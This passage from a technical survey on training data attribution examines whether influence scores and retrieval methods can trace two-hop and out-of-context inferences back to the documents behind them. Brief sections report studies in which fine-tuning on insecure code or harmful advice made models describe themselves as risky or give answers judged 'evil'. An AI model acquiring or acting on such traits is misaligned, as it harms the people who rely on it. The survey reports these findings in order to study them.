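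Shi finds that the second step works but the bridge is wrong, in an experiment where the first fact came from fine-tuning and the second from pretraining. Zhang, Wang and colleagues find that the bridge is right but the second step is missing, and their failures involved second facts that the model had never practised. The two findings therefore don't necessarily conflict. Balesni and colleagues' invented chains probably had both problems, which would explain why fixing the order of the layers was not enough.

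These results make it unlikely that a model could answer "Slovenia" from documents 1 and 2 alone. During pretraining, it might learn to represent Ilse Varn's birthplace as Tolmin, but document 2 alone would give it no practice in using Tolmin to find a country. Its chances would be better if the corpus also described other people from Tolmin as Slovenian. Without those texts, which would not mention Ilse Varn, the model might fail to answer even though it had learned both facts.

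## Whether tracing methods find both documents behind a composed answer

Suppose a model answers "Slovenia" when asked for Ilse Varn's country of birth, but would not do so if either document 1 or document 2 were missing from its training data. A good tracing method should rank both documents near the top. No published study seems to have tested this for answers that a model produces by combining facts stored in its weights.

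Existing benchmarks for fact tracing can't show whether a method finds both documents. As *DATE-LM* (2025) points out, they are built around atomic facts, which a single document can state in full. Their scores would also hide a missing document, because under mean reciprocal rank a method that ranked one document first and never found the other would get a perfect score.

### Two-step arithmetic

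The closest test to a direct one is from mathematics. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Some questions were arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7, which the smaller model solved step by step in writing. The researchers searched the top 500 documents for each answer. They also counted an answer as found if one document contained 7 − 4 = 3 and another contained 3 × 7 = 21.

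Across all the mathematical questions, the 500 top-ranked documents contained the answer twice for the smaller model, both times with the steps in separate documents, and never for the larger one. For questions about single facts, the top 500 contained the answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of the sample found documents that contained the answer to a step but ranked below the top 500. The top documents often contained similar calculations with other numbers.

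Because the model wrote out its steps, the documents behind each step should have been easier to find than in latent two-hop recall. But the low counts don't carry over to facts, because a model can calculate 7 − 4 without having memorised the answer, whereas it must have memorised where Tolmin is. The counts still suggest that documents showing how to combine information can outrank the documents that supply it.

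### Predictions for each method

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on five tasks. Methods based on word overlap, gradients and text embeddings agreed little with one another, so each kind needs its own prediction of whether it will find both documents behind the answer to "In which country was Ilse Varn born?"

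| Method | Document 1 | Document 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Word search with the question only | High, because it contains her name | Not found, because it shares only "in" |
| Word search with question and answer | High | Somewhere among the documents containing "Slovenia" |
| Second word search, adding "Tolmin" | High | High |
| Text embeddings | High | Somewhere among texts about places in Slovenia |
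| Gradient scores | High if the model uses Tolmin as a bridge | High only if it trained the layers that take the second step |

### Word search and the missing name

The question doesn't name Tolmin, so its words lead only to document 1. *Performance Prediction for Multi-hop Questions* (2023) describes this as a standard case in document retrieval, where a searcher needs information from the first document to find the second.

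HotpotQA is a set of questions that mostly require two Wikipedia paragraphs. In *Multi-Hop Paragraph Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2019), a word search found at least one of the two paragraphs in its top 32 results for over 90% of questions, but often missed the other. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) reports that the top 20 results contained both for only 35.1% of questions. Adding every paragraph that those 20 linked to raised the figure to 75.4%. BM25, a word-search method, does worse when a question needs more steps. *Multi-step Entity-centric Information Retrieval for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2019) reports that BM25 found all the evidence for 53.7% of the "easy" questions, most of which need one step, and 25.9% of the "hard" ones.

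These searches are for a reader who doesn't know the answer yet, but a tracing query can include the model's answer. Document 2 then shares one rare word with the query, which may not be enough to find it. With typical BM25 settings ($k=1.2$, $b=0.75$) and an average document length of 400 words, "Slovenia" adds 1.68 times its IDF weight to document 2's score. A 400-word page that uses the word ten times gets 1.96 times the weight and ranks higher. The sentence "Slovenia is a country in Europe" also ranks higher than document 2, because it matches "country" as well.

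A second search with "Tolmin" would solve this, although it would return the same documents if the model had guessed "Slovenia" from the surname.

### When the gradients overlap

A gradient score is high when the query and the document push the same weights in the same direction. A toy model shows what this means for a composed answer. Let $a$ be how strongly "Ilse Varn" leads to "Tolmin", $b$ how strongly the later layers lead from "Tolmin" to "Slovenia", and $u$ how much the model favours "Slovenia" for any question about a country. The support for the right answer is

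$$s = ab + u.$$

The earlier layers' separate copy of the second fact, with strength $c$, plays no part in the two-hop answer.

Suppose $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.5$. A small increase in $a$ raises $s$ by 0.5 times as much, a small increase in $b$ by 0.8 times as much, and a small increase in $u$ by the same amount. If we ignore the Hessian and any scaling, a document's score is the sum of the changes it makes to $a$, $b$ and $u$, each multiplied by its factor of 0.5, 0.8 or 1.

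| Document | What it pushes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Document 1 | $a$ by 1 | 0.5 |
| Document 2, if it trains only the earlier layers | $c$ by 1, $u$ by 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Document 2, if it also trains the later layers | $b$ and $c$ by 1, $u$ by 0.1 | 0.9 |
| A page that merely mentions Slovenia | $u$ by 0.1 | 0.1 |

The sizes of the pushes are arbitrary. But if document 2 trains only the earlier layers, its score doesn't distinguish it from the thousands of pages in a real corpus that merely mention Slovenia.

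The experiments on storing facts twice suggest that a plain statement like document 2 often trains only the earlier layers. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) similarly reports that a model consistently failed questions when the fact needed for the second step had appeared only as the first step in two-hop training questions.

In the toy model, then, $b$ may come mainly from a third kind of document that implies Tolmin's location in passing, such as "Marta Kos grew up in Tolmin and skis for Slovenia." In that case, an influence method should rank this sentence highly, even though it isn't about Ilse Varn.

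Document 1 can also end up with a low score. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* identifies two ways a model retrieves a fact learned in fine-tuning. It can add the fact while processing the entity's name, or recall it at the last position, just before answering. Only the first is likely to help with a two-hop question, since Shi found that the second hop starts reading the bridge in the middle layers. If document 1 mainly trained recall at the last position, the model could complete "Ilse Varn was born in" even though document 1 contributed little to its answer about her country.

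In a related paper, *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) found that models fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" could name the language spoken in his city. They also found that models can learn facts in both early and late layers, and that the two lead to different kinds of generalization.

Even for single facts, many top-ranked passages merely share a word with the fact. In the top ten lists of Sindlinger and colleagues, many sentences named only one entity, 4% to 9% stated the same relation for another answer, and 2% to 13% contained only the words for the relation, such as "capital of".

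Subtracting the influence on a wrong answer, here "Italy", as they do, would remove the influence of text that favours countries in general but keep that of everything that favours Slovenia. Subtracting the influence on "Slovenia" for an invented person born in Trieste might work better. Pages that merely mention Slovenia should help that answer about as much as they help the right one, so $u$ would cancel in the toy model.

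### Finding the bridge inside the model

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal components that contributed to one output, such as a composed answer. It doesn't trace the output to training data. Researchers group components with similar meanings to make the graph readable.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model do this grouping for 100 two-hop prompts, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The language model found a group for the intermediate step (Texas in this example) in 97 of the graphs for Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion weights. A manual check of the other three graphs found the components in two of them. Switching the group off made the right answer less probable, and doubling the group's strength made that answer more probable.

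This is good evidence that the model computes the bridge and uses it, but we can't tell from it whether the model learned where Dallas is from one document or from thousands. Researchers could, however, use a graph to choose which internal components to trace back to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) replace the loss on the answer with a measurement of one internal component, then estimate which training examples influenced that component. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, leaving out the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or suppressed the formation of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. Leaving out random examples had almost no effect.

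For Ilse Varn, one could measure how strongly the model represents Tolmin while reading the two-hop question. Pages that only mention Slovenia should have little influence on that measurement, so fewer other pages would rank near document 1. One could then measure the step from Tolmin to Slovenia to look for document 2. Chen, Luo and Pan did not study factual recall, so this remains a proposal.

### Both documents in the prompt

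Researchers can much more easily find out what each document contributes when both are in the prompt, because they can delete text without retraining the model. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (Meng, Mohammed and Monz, 2026), a model with 27 billion weights answered two-hop questions from two documents, often in different languages. The researchers first discarded every question that the tested models could answer without all the documents.

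The model sometimes answered the whole question correctly but failed when asked for the bridge alone. With documents in mixed languages, this happened for 12% of its correct answers to English questions and 33% of those to Chinese questions. For the English questions, Meng and colleagues erased parts of the documents and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Even when the model couldn't name the bridge, the first document accounted for at least a third of the two documents' combined effect. Adding documents on a topic similar to the first one's also hurt accuracy more than adding unrelated documents.

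Failing to name a bridge is therefore weak evidence that the first document played no part. But both texts were in the model's context, where it could compare their words directly. A model answering from its weights can use only the changes that training on each document made to those weights, so the result doesn't predict how influence scores would rank the documents.

### What a decisive test would need

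The test needs invented facts, so that researchers know every document that states them. *DataDignity* (2026) provides FakeWiki, a benchmark of 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles that a model learns through continued pretraining. The task is to identify which article supports a response, and the benchmark includes misleading articles on similar topics. A two-hop version would need pairs of articles linked by an invented entity that appears in both.

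1. **Write the chains.** Each person gets a separate town, and the two facts never share a document. The corpus also includes many texts that name the person, the town or the country without stating either fact.
2. **Show that the model combines the facts.** It has to answer directly, without written reasoning, and do clearly better than it would with the answers shuffled between questions.
3. **Remove documents and retrain.** The comparison needs models trained without the first document, without the second, and without both. If a fact has several wordings, all of them have to go.
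4. **Score the rankings.** A question counts as a success only if both documents are in the top ten, or at least one wording of each.

The removals separate a composed answer from its imitations:

| Source of the answer | Without the first document | Without the second | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two facts combined | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| A guess from the name | Kept | Kept | Kept |
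| A hint at the country in the first document | Lost | Kept | Lost |

Removing both documents also provides a baseline. If the right answer is more probable with only the first document removed than with both removed, the second document helps by itself, perhaps just by mentioning the country.

A single retraining run can test many questions at once. With 400 chains, researchers could keep both documents for 100 chains and apply each of the three removals to a different 100. Rotating the groups over four runs would put every chain through all four conditions. Repeating those runs with three seeds, for 12 runs in total, would account for retraining noise.

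The all-or-nothing score has a precedent in document retrieval. *Combining Lexical and Dense Retrieval for Computationally Efficient Multi-hop Question Answering* (2021) gives a question a score of 1 if the search returns both required passages and 0 otherwise. A useful control would run the tracing methods on chains where the model knows both facts but can't combine them. BM25 would return the same documents as before. In the toy model, $b$ would be zero, so the gradient score of document 1 should drop to zero too.

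### Why the test is hard to build

The design fails at its second step if models can't combine two invented facts from separate documents, as Balesni and colleagues found, because there are then no composed answers to trace.

When the researchers combine one invented fact with one real one, the model answers some questions correctly, but the real fact has no single source. To remove the second document for a question about the creator of Scala, they would have to find every page in the pretraining data that states or implies who created the language.

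Another option is to train the model on texts that use the second fact in passing, as the sentence about Marta Kos does. But if the corpus says that Marta was born in Tolmin and also that she was born in Slovenia, the model could learn the second fact, that Tolmin is in Slovenia, from these two statements. Removing document 2 might then not change the answer about Ilse, even if the model does combine two facts to produce it.

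A different kind of model might avoid the problem. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a standard transformer answers almost none of the test questions, whose bridges appear in no two-hop training example. The paper introduces Baton, a family of models that run through their layers twice and pass the bridge to the second round as an input word. Two of the three variants answered these questions almost perfectly when Zhang and Chen trained them to predict only the answer. With training on every word, as in ordinary language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the model still recalled both facts. Researchers could use a model trained only on answers, or perhaps stop ordinary training when accuracy is near its peak.

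Baton would make document 2 easier to find, though. Because it uses the same layers in both rounds, $b$ and $c$ in the toy model would be largely the same number, and training on "Tolmin is in Slovenia" would change the weights it uses to answer the two-hop question. A method that found both documents in Baton could still miss document 2 in a standard transformer.

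## Facts inferred from documents that only hint at them

Documents 1 and 2 each supply one step of the proof that Ilse Varn was born in Slovenia. Training data can also imply a fact through many small hints, none of which amounts to such a step. **Out-of-context inference**, which most papers call out-of-context reasoning, means drawing a conclusion from training documents that do not state it and are not in the prompt. Two-hop recall also fits this definition, but it depends on two particular statements, while most of the cases below depend on a pattern across many documents. The model could usually draw the conclusion without any one of those documents.

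### How three distances single out a town

Suppose document 1 were missing, and three other documents gave only the distance from Ilse Varn's birthplace to the cities A, B and C. All three distances are 500 km. An invented flat map has four possible towns:

| Town | km to A | km to B | km to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Q | 500 | 500 | 1,100 |
| R | 500 | 940 | 500 |
| S | 940 | 500 | 500 |

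Any one distance fits three towns, any two distances fit two towns, and all three distances fit only P. No document names P as her birthplace. The reader also needs the map, which has to come from another source.

If the distances contain errors, an ideal reasoner would weigh the towns instead of crossing them out. When the errors are independent, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a town $t$ after documents $d_1$ to $d_n$:

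$$P(t \mid d_1,\dots,d_n) \;\propto\; P(t)\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(d_i \mid t).$$

$P(t)$ is the probability of town $t$ before considering any of these documents, and $P(d_i \mid t)$ measures how well document $d_i$ fits that town. A single factor may barely change the ranking of towns, but the product of thousands can. A language model doesn't have to calculate anything like this, but the formula helps explain some of its successes and errors.

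### Naming a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) ran what appears to be the first systematic test of this kind of inference. They were concerned that developers might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data but leave enough hints for a model to infer it.

They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to give the distances and compass directions between these places and known cities. One training document put City 50337 at 16,900 km from Sydney. Several choices made the task harder:

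- The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so no close neighbour gave a code name away.
- Each distance had a random error of up to 200 km, so the model couldn't match it to a figure it had memorised.
- No training document asked which city a code name stood for.

The researchers compared each coded place with 500 known cities, using five wordings per question. That made 25,225 documents, 5,045 for each place. An instruction in every document revealed that the codes stood for real cities, so the model didn't have to work this out.

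The ten fine-tuned models named the coded city correctly 56% of the time on average. To check that the models had linked each code to its own city, Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often they gave each correct name regardless of which code was in the question. A model that always answered "Paris" would be right for one code in five, so this baseline can't average more than 20%.

The models could also combine a city's inferred location with facts about food from pretraining. When asked which of five dishes was common in a city identified by a code, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%, even though the other four came from neighbouring countries.

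The failures show how much the answers depended on a city's fame. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris, but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Treutlein and colleagues therefore chose famous cities for the main experiment, so $P(t)$ in the formula was already high for the right answers. The model may have used the distances to find a region and fame to pick a city within it. Its answers still weren't guesses in the sense used for names, because they changed with the distances.

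GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, but the two may differ in more than size. Both are several generations old, so these success rates are weak evidence of how well current models would do.

### Evidence from single coin flips

A test with biased coins used documents that each held even weaker evidence. Every training document gave the result of one flip, and the model was later tested on whether a coin landed on its favoured side 70% or 80% of the time. If heads is the favoured side, one head multiplies the odds of 80% against 70% by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and one tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Even an ideal reasoner would need at least 122 flips to choose correctly nine times out of ten.

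All the models preferred the answer 0.8, whichever coin they had been trained on, but those trained on the 0.8 coin preferred it more strongly. From the models' answer probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The flips had therefore influenced the models, but did not reliably lead them to the right answer.

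Another test used 19 simple functions with random names, and each basic training document gave one input and its output. The models could write most of the simple definitions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. They could also work out an input from an output, although training had shown only the opposite order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse didn't prevent this because the models could apply a general skill from pretraining, inverting a function, whereas the curse concerns arbitrary links between new names.

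### Training documents in the prompt

Putting the training documents in the prompt helped less here than putting the facts in the prompt usually did for reversed and two-hop questions. Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the documents in the prompt and had it answer without written reasoning. It did no better than the baseline on the cities and the coins. The newer GPT-4o did better on the cities, but still worse than fine-tuned models.

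The comparison favours fine-tuning, because fine-tuning used thousands of documents per city and nobody tuned the prompts. However, going from 10 documents to 200 brought little or no improvement. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably link "City 50337" to a place during training and use that link later, rather than recalling individual training examples and combining them when asked.

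### Inferences about chatbots, news sources and the model itself

A year earlier, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) had tested in *Taken out of context* whether models act on facts that their prompts don't mention. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. The test prompt named a chatbot and asked it a question without describing its task. With 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model did the right task at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, it reached 17%. When the prompt named only the chatbot's maker, so that the model had to combine two documents, the best model reached 9%.

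In these tests, a document states the fact and the model only has to apply it. Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to inference from hints. Two invented news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained unsourced descriptions, each agreeing with one of the two sources. When at least 75% of these unsourced descriptions agreed with TechNews, the model gave the TechNews version for 92% to 100% of the other 20 chatbots. When the split was even, it did so for 60%. No document stated which source was reliable, so the model's answer about one chatbot depended partly on documents about 40 others.

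Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to always take the riskier of two options. Some of them could then report that they were risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a similar case, in which a model trained on insecure code described its own code as insecure. The same paper also describes a model that learned to give bird names from the 19th century and then acted as if it lived in that century. In these cases, the training examples imply a general description of the model's behaviour that no single example states.

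All these results come from fine-tuning on narrow datasets in which nearly every document is relevant to the fact being inferred. In pretraining data, the hints would be scattered among millions of irrelevant texts, which could make the inference harder. Treutlein and colleagues note that the greater variety of pretraining data could also make it easier.

### Documents that teach a method

Influence scores for an inferred fact would have to detect many weak effects. Ruis and colleagues observed something similar for mathematics. They searched the top-ranked documents for answers, which they often found for factual questions but hardly ever for mathematical ones. They also examined whether the same documents influenced the model's answers to several questions.

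Each model answered 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions, and the researchers measured how closely the documents' influence scores for one question correlated with their scores for another. The scores were clearly correlated for many pairs of mathematical questions of the same kind, such as two questions about finding the slope between two points. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with others that used different numbers. Most pairs of factual questions showed no such correlation.

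The most influential documents for slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope. Code or a formula for doing so appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. Mathematical answers also depended less on each document. To test whether shared wording caused the correlations, Ruis and colleagues used control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation. These mostly showed no correlation, though some of the effect did seem to come from the formatting of the reasoning steps.

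The study supports the idea that models learn a general method from many examples, and it suggests that each factual answer depends on a largely separate set of documents. But for the larger model, the top 500 documents for a factual question usually didn't contain the answer.

The missing answers aren't evidence that the models inferred those facts either. Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the pretraining data, so the most important documents may lie outside it. They also chose the factual questions so that each model got half of them wrong, and the highest-scoring documents for a wrong answer need not contain the right one. The questions for the larger model were also more obscure.

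"City 50337 is Paris" resembles both kinds of answer, because the model needs distances for one particular place and general geography to interpret them. If the pattern Ruis and colleagues found holds here, the documents about City 50337 should influence the model's answers to every question about that city, including its name, country and food. Texts about world geography should influence its answers about all five cities. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues suggested in 2023 that influence functions could be used to study such cases, but nobody seems to have published a test on inferred facts.

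### Removing indirect evidence for grammar

The closest published test concerns grammar. A language model can learn to prefer a grammatical construction even if researchers remove the sentences that contain it from the training data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used influence functions to find out which of the remaining sentences lead the model to this preference.

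Researchers trained models with 67 million weights on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. One is the rule that makes "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" correct and "noticed herself" wrong. For each phenomenon, they ranked the training sentences by their influence on the model's preference for the correct versions. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction and retrained the model on the rest.

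Accuracy fell more than it did after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. This was true for all 15 phenomena, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by BM25 had less effect, so shared words don't explain the result. Removing the sentences for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so their effect was fairly specific.

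So influence scores can identify a set of hints that matter together. The experiment doesn't establish that any single sentence in the set matters, and the largest drops were mostly for phenomena that the models had hardly learned. It also left the sentences with the construction in the training data, so it can't show that the hints alone would have been enough. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a conflicting study by Oba and colleagues (2024), who inserted invented words into training text and found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not from indirect ones.

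Dai and colleagues could check whether the chosen sentences made sense, because linguists have theories about which structures are related. For the rule about "themselves", one influential sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It contains the same kind of pronoun but not the relative clause ("who left Victoria") that makes the test sentence difficult. They point out that when an influential document for a fact doesn't entail the answer, it is hard to tell whether the document is meaningful or noise.

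### Scoring documents against a concept

An ordinary influence score measures a document's effect on the probability of one particular text. It can therefore pick out documents that match the text's wording or side topics rather than the point of interest. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure the effect on a concept inside the model. They represent the concept as a direction $v$ in the hidden states of one layer. If $a(q)$ is the model's hidden state when it reads query $q$, the strength of the concept is $s(q) = v \cdot a(q)$, and the score becomes

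$$\mathcal{I}_v(z,q) = -\,\nabla s(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

As before, $H$ is the Hessian and $L(z)$ is the loss on training document $z$. The minus sign makes the score positive for documents that strengthen the concept.

The tests concerned character traits rather than facts. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models with 7 billion and 8 billion weights on datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. This training can make a model give answers to unrelated questions that a judge model rates as "evil". They ranked the examples, removed the highest-scoring ones, and trained again. Removing examples ranked by Concept Influence changed the trait more effectively than removing those ranked by ordinary influence functions in all four datasets.

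For one query, a violent reply about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy, the ordinary scores pointed to groups of training examples about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants. The concept scores pointed to groups about conspiracy theories, oppression and crime. Scoring 1,000 examples took about as long with either method. A simpler version that only compares each example's hidden state with $v$ was 20 times faster, but it sometimes failed when the training examples were about a very different subject from the test, as with the mathematical mistakes. On a real dataset of assistant conversations, the simpler version gave the best results, and Concept Influence was not consistently better than ordinary scores.

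For City 50337, a researcher could look for a direction that represents Paris and measure its strength when the model reads the code name. This should give less weight to documents that merely share the format of the question. But the success with traits probably wouldn't carry over, because a distance to Sydney has no recognisable connection with Paris, whereas a piece of harmful medical advice is recognisably harmful by itself. Ordinary pages about Paris might rank high instead, because they helped to form the direction. The researcher also has to choose the concept in advance, so the method can't reveal an inference that nobody suspected.

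Grouping training examples by theme, as Kowal and colleagues do, may be more useful here, because a reader would learn more from a group labelled "distances from City 50337" than from any single document in it.

### Opening the first document on the list

Suppose an influence method perfectly ranked all 25,225 documents by their effect on the answer "City 50337 is Paris", and the top document said that the city is 16,900 km from Sydney. That distance fits London about equally well, so the document would not explain the answer, which comes from the pattern across thousands of documents. If all 5,045 documents about the city contributed equally, the top ten would account for only 0.2% of their combined effect.

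None of the training documents entails the answer, so a search would find no supporting documents, and BM25 would probably return misleading ones. Paris was very likely among the known cities for the other four code names, so the word "Paris" would appear in about 40 documents. The code "50337" appears in more than 5,000, so BM25 would give it a much lower weight. The top results for "City 50337 is Paris" would then be documents giving distances between Paris and a different hidden city.

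Sindlinger and colleagues' tests exclude such cases by design. The distance experiment could still be a good test for influence methods, since geometry would serve the same purpose as linguistic theory does in Dai and colleagues' work. If a known city is equally far from Paris and London, its distance doesn't help distinguish them. Its influence on "Paris" minus its influence on "London" should therefore be close to zero, while known cities much closer to one than to the other should score higher.

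To check that the whole set of documents caused the answer, researchers could change all the distances and directions for City 50337 to fit Rome and train the model again. It should then answer "Rome". Changing only the document about Sydney would probably make no difference.

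## How influence scores divide credit among joint and redundant documents

The distances to City 50337 together determined the model's answer, but removing any one of them would probably have changed nothing. A list with one score per document can't express this, and it loses information even when there are only two documents.

Call the two documents $a$ and $b$. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if a model answers correctly after training on the rest of the corpus plus the documents in $S$, and 0 if it doesn't. In practice, $v$ would be a probability averaged over several seeds. Suppose the model fails when trained without either document, so $v(\emptyset)=0$.

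- **Joint causes.** The model needs both documents. This is the case for documents 1 and 2 if the model combines them to answer "Slovenia". Then $v(ab)=1$, but $v(a)=v(b)=0$.
- **Redundant causes.** Either document suffices, as two biographies of Ilse Varn might for her birthplace. Then $v(a)=v(b)=v(ab)=1$.

If two documents are joint causes of an answer, removing either one destroys it. Each document therefore has a removal effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2, although removing both documents has an effect of only 1. If the documents are redundant causes, removing one changes nothing, so each has an effect of 0, even though removing both would destroy the answer.

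### Averaging over random orders

The Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, avoids sums that are too large or too small. Imagine adding the $n$ documents one at a time in a random order. Each document gets credit for the change in $v$ when it arrives, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all $n!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\,v(\text{documents before } i \text{, plus } i) - v(\text{documents before } i)\,\big].$$

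Two documents can be added in two possible orders. When they are joint causes, the second one added completes the answer and gets the credit, and when they are redundant, the first one does. Each document comes first in one order and second in the other, so each has a Shapley value of ½ in both cases. Shapley values always add up to the total effect of all the documents, here 1, but in this example they don't distinguish joint causes from redundant ones.

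The pairwise interaction separates the two cases. It is the effect of both documents together minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$v(ab) - v(a) - v(b) + v(\emptyset).$$

| Measure | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effects | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley values | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Pairwise interaction | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |

### One document for the birthplace, nine for the country

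Suppose only document 1 states that Ilse Varn was born in Tolmin, while nine other documents state that Tolmin is in Slovenia. The model can combine the two facts to infer that Varn was born in Slovenia, for which it needs document 1 and any one of the nine. The removal effect is then 1 for document 1 and 0 for each of the nine.

The Shapley values follow from the order in which the ten documents arrive:

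- Document 1 completes the answer if at least one country document is already there. It fails to do so only when it comes first, which happens in one order out of ten. Its value is therefore 9/10.
- A particular country document completes the answer only if document 1 is there and the other eight country documents are not. Document 1 has to come first and this document second, which has a probability of 1/10 × 1/9 = 1/90.

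The values add up to 1, since 9/10 + 9 × 1/90 = 1. Whether this division seems fair depends on what the credit is for. If nine website owners all wanted payment for the same fact, a buyer could do without any one of them, and each owner's share of 1/90 reflects that.

The division is an odd account of how the model reached its answer. The answer depends equally on the birthplace and the country, yet the nine country documents together get only 1/10 of the credit. With a single country document, each fact would have received ½. Copying that document eight times moves most of its credit to document 1, which hasn't changed.

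Treating the nine documents as a single contributor would restore the even split and give each of them 1/18. But someone would have to decide which documents state the same fact, since the Shapley value doesn't determine that. To make the model lose the answer, a developer would have to delete either document 1 or all nine others, and the values don't show this.

### Why influence functions follow the removal effects

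An influence function makes a linear estimate starting from the model trained on all the documents. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that the estimated change in the loss on a query for a group of documents is the sum of its members' scores. They point out that removing one member of a cluster might hardly change the model, even if removing the whole cluster would change it a lot.

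In the two-document example, let $w_a$ and $w_b$ be the documents' weights, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The simplest formulas that match the values of $v$ are $w_a w_b$ for joint causes and $1-(1-w_a)(1-w_b)$ for redundant ones. The derivative with respect to $w_a$ is $w_b$ in the first case and $1-w_b$ in the second. At the full dataset, both weights are 1, so the derivatives are 1 and 0, the same as the removal effects. A real model may respond differently to partly weighted documents, and its scores for redundant documents would usually be small rather than exactly zero.

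The same formulas also lead to the Shapley values. If all the weights rise together from 0 to 1, a document's average derivative along the way equals its Shapley value, a standard result in game theory. For one of the nine country documents, the average is

$$\int_0^1 w\,(1-w)^8\,dw = \frac{1}{90}.$$

An influence score uses only the derivative at the end of this path, where the other eight documents already supply the fact.

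Koh and colleagues tested the straight-line estimate on linear classifiers, using 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets. Each group contained 0.25% to 25% of the training examples, and most groups consisted of similar examples. The estimates ranked the groups in much the same order as retraining did, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99, but were usually too small.

For $k$ identical copies of an example in a two-class linear model, they derive a closer estimate of the effect on a prediction:

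$$\frac{k\,I}{1-k\,h}.$$

Here $I$ is the influence of one copy, and $h$ is roughly that copy's share of the loss's curvature in the direction it pushes the weights. If $h$ is 0.1, removing one copy has an effect of about 1.1 $I$. Removing nine has an effect of 90 $I$, ten times the sum of their scores, because little else in the data constrains the weights in that direction. They also give counterexamples in which the straight-line estimate has the wrong sign. They leave open whether neural networks behave like their linear models.

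### Facts stated very often

Saturation means that each further statement of a fact has less effect because the model already knows it. In a simple example, the log-odds of the right answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, are −4 when no document states the fact, and each statement adds 1. The effects in the table are drops in probability, in percentage points.

| Statements | Probability of the answer | Removing one | Sum of the single effects | Removing all |
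|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 115.5 | 71.3 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.4 | 4.2 | 98.0 |

When there are five statements, the effects of removing each one alone add up to more than the effect of removing them all, as with joint causes, but when there are ten, they add up to far less, as with redundant causes. The statements are identical, so whether a document is needed or replaceable can depend on how many others there are.

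The credit each statement gets also depends on how its effect is measured. On the log-odds scale, every statement in this example contributes exactly 1, so the effects add up. But a real model also saturates in a second way, which a change of scale doesn't remove. Once the model predicts a sentence well, the loss on that sentence has a small gradient, so a tenth statement changes the weights less than the first did. An influence score multiplies the gradients of the query and the document, and both are small for a well-known fact.

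Scaling gradients to length one, as TrackStar does, restores the length of those that have shrunk. But much of a shrunken gradient may come from parts of the document that the model has not learned, rather than from the fact.

The one-step test of Chang and colleagues averages the effects of single passages, so it can't measure how passages work together. Ten copies of a passage get the same average as one. A passage that helps only in combination with another gets no credit for that combination unless the model has already learned from the other.

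### Adding a term for every pair

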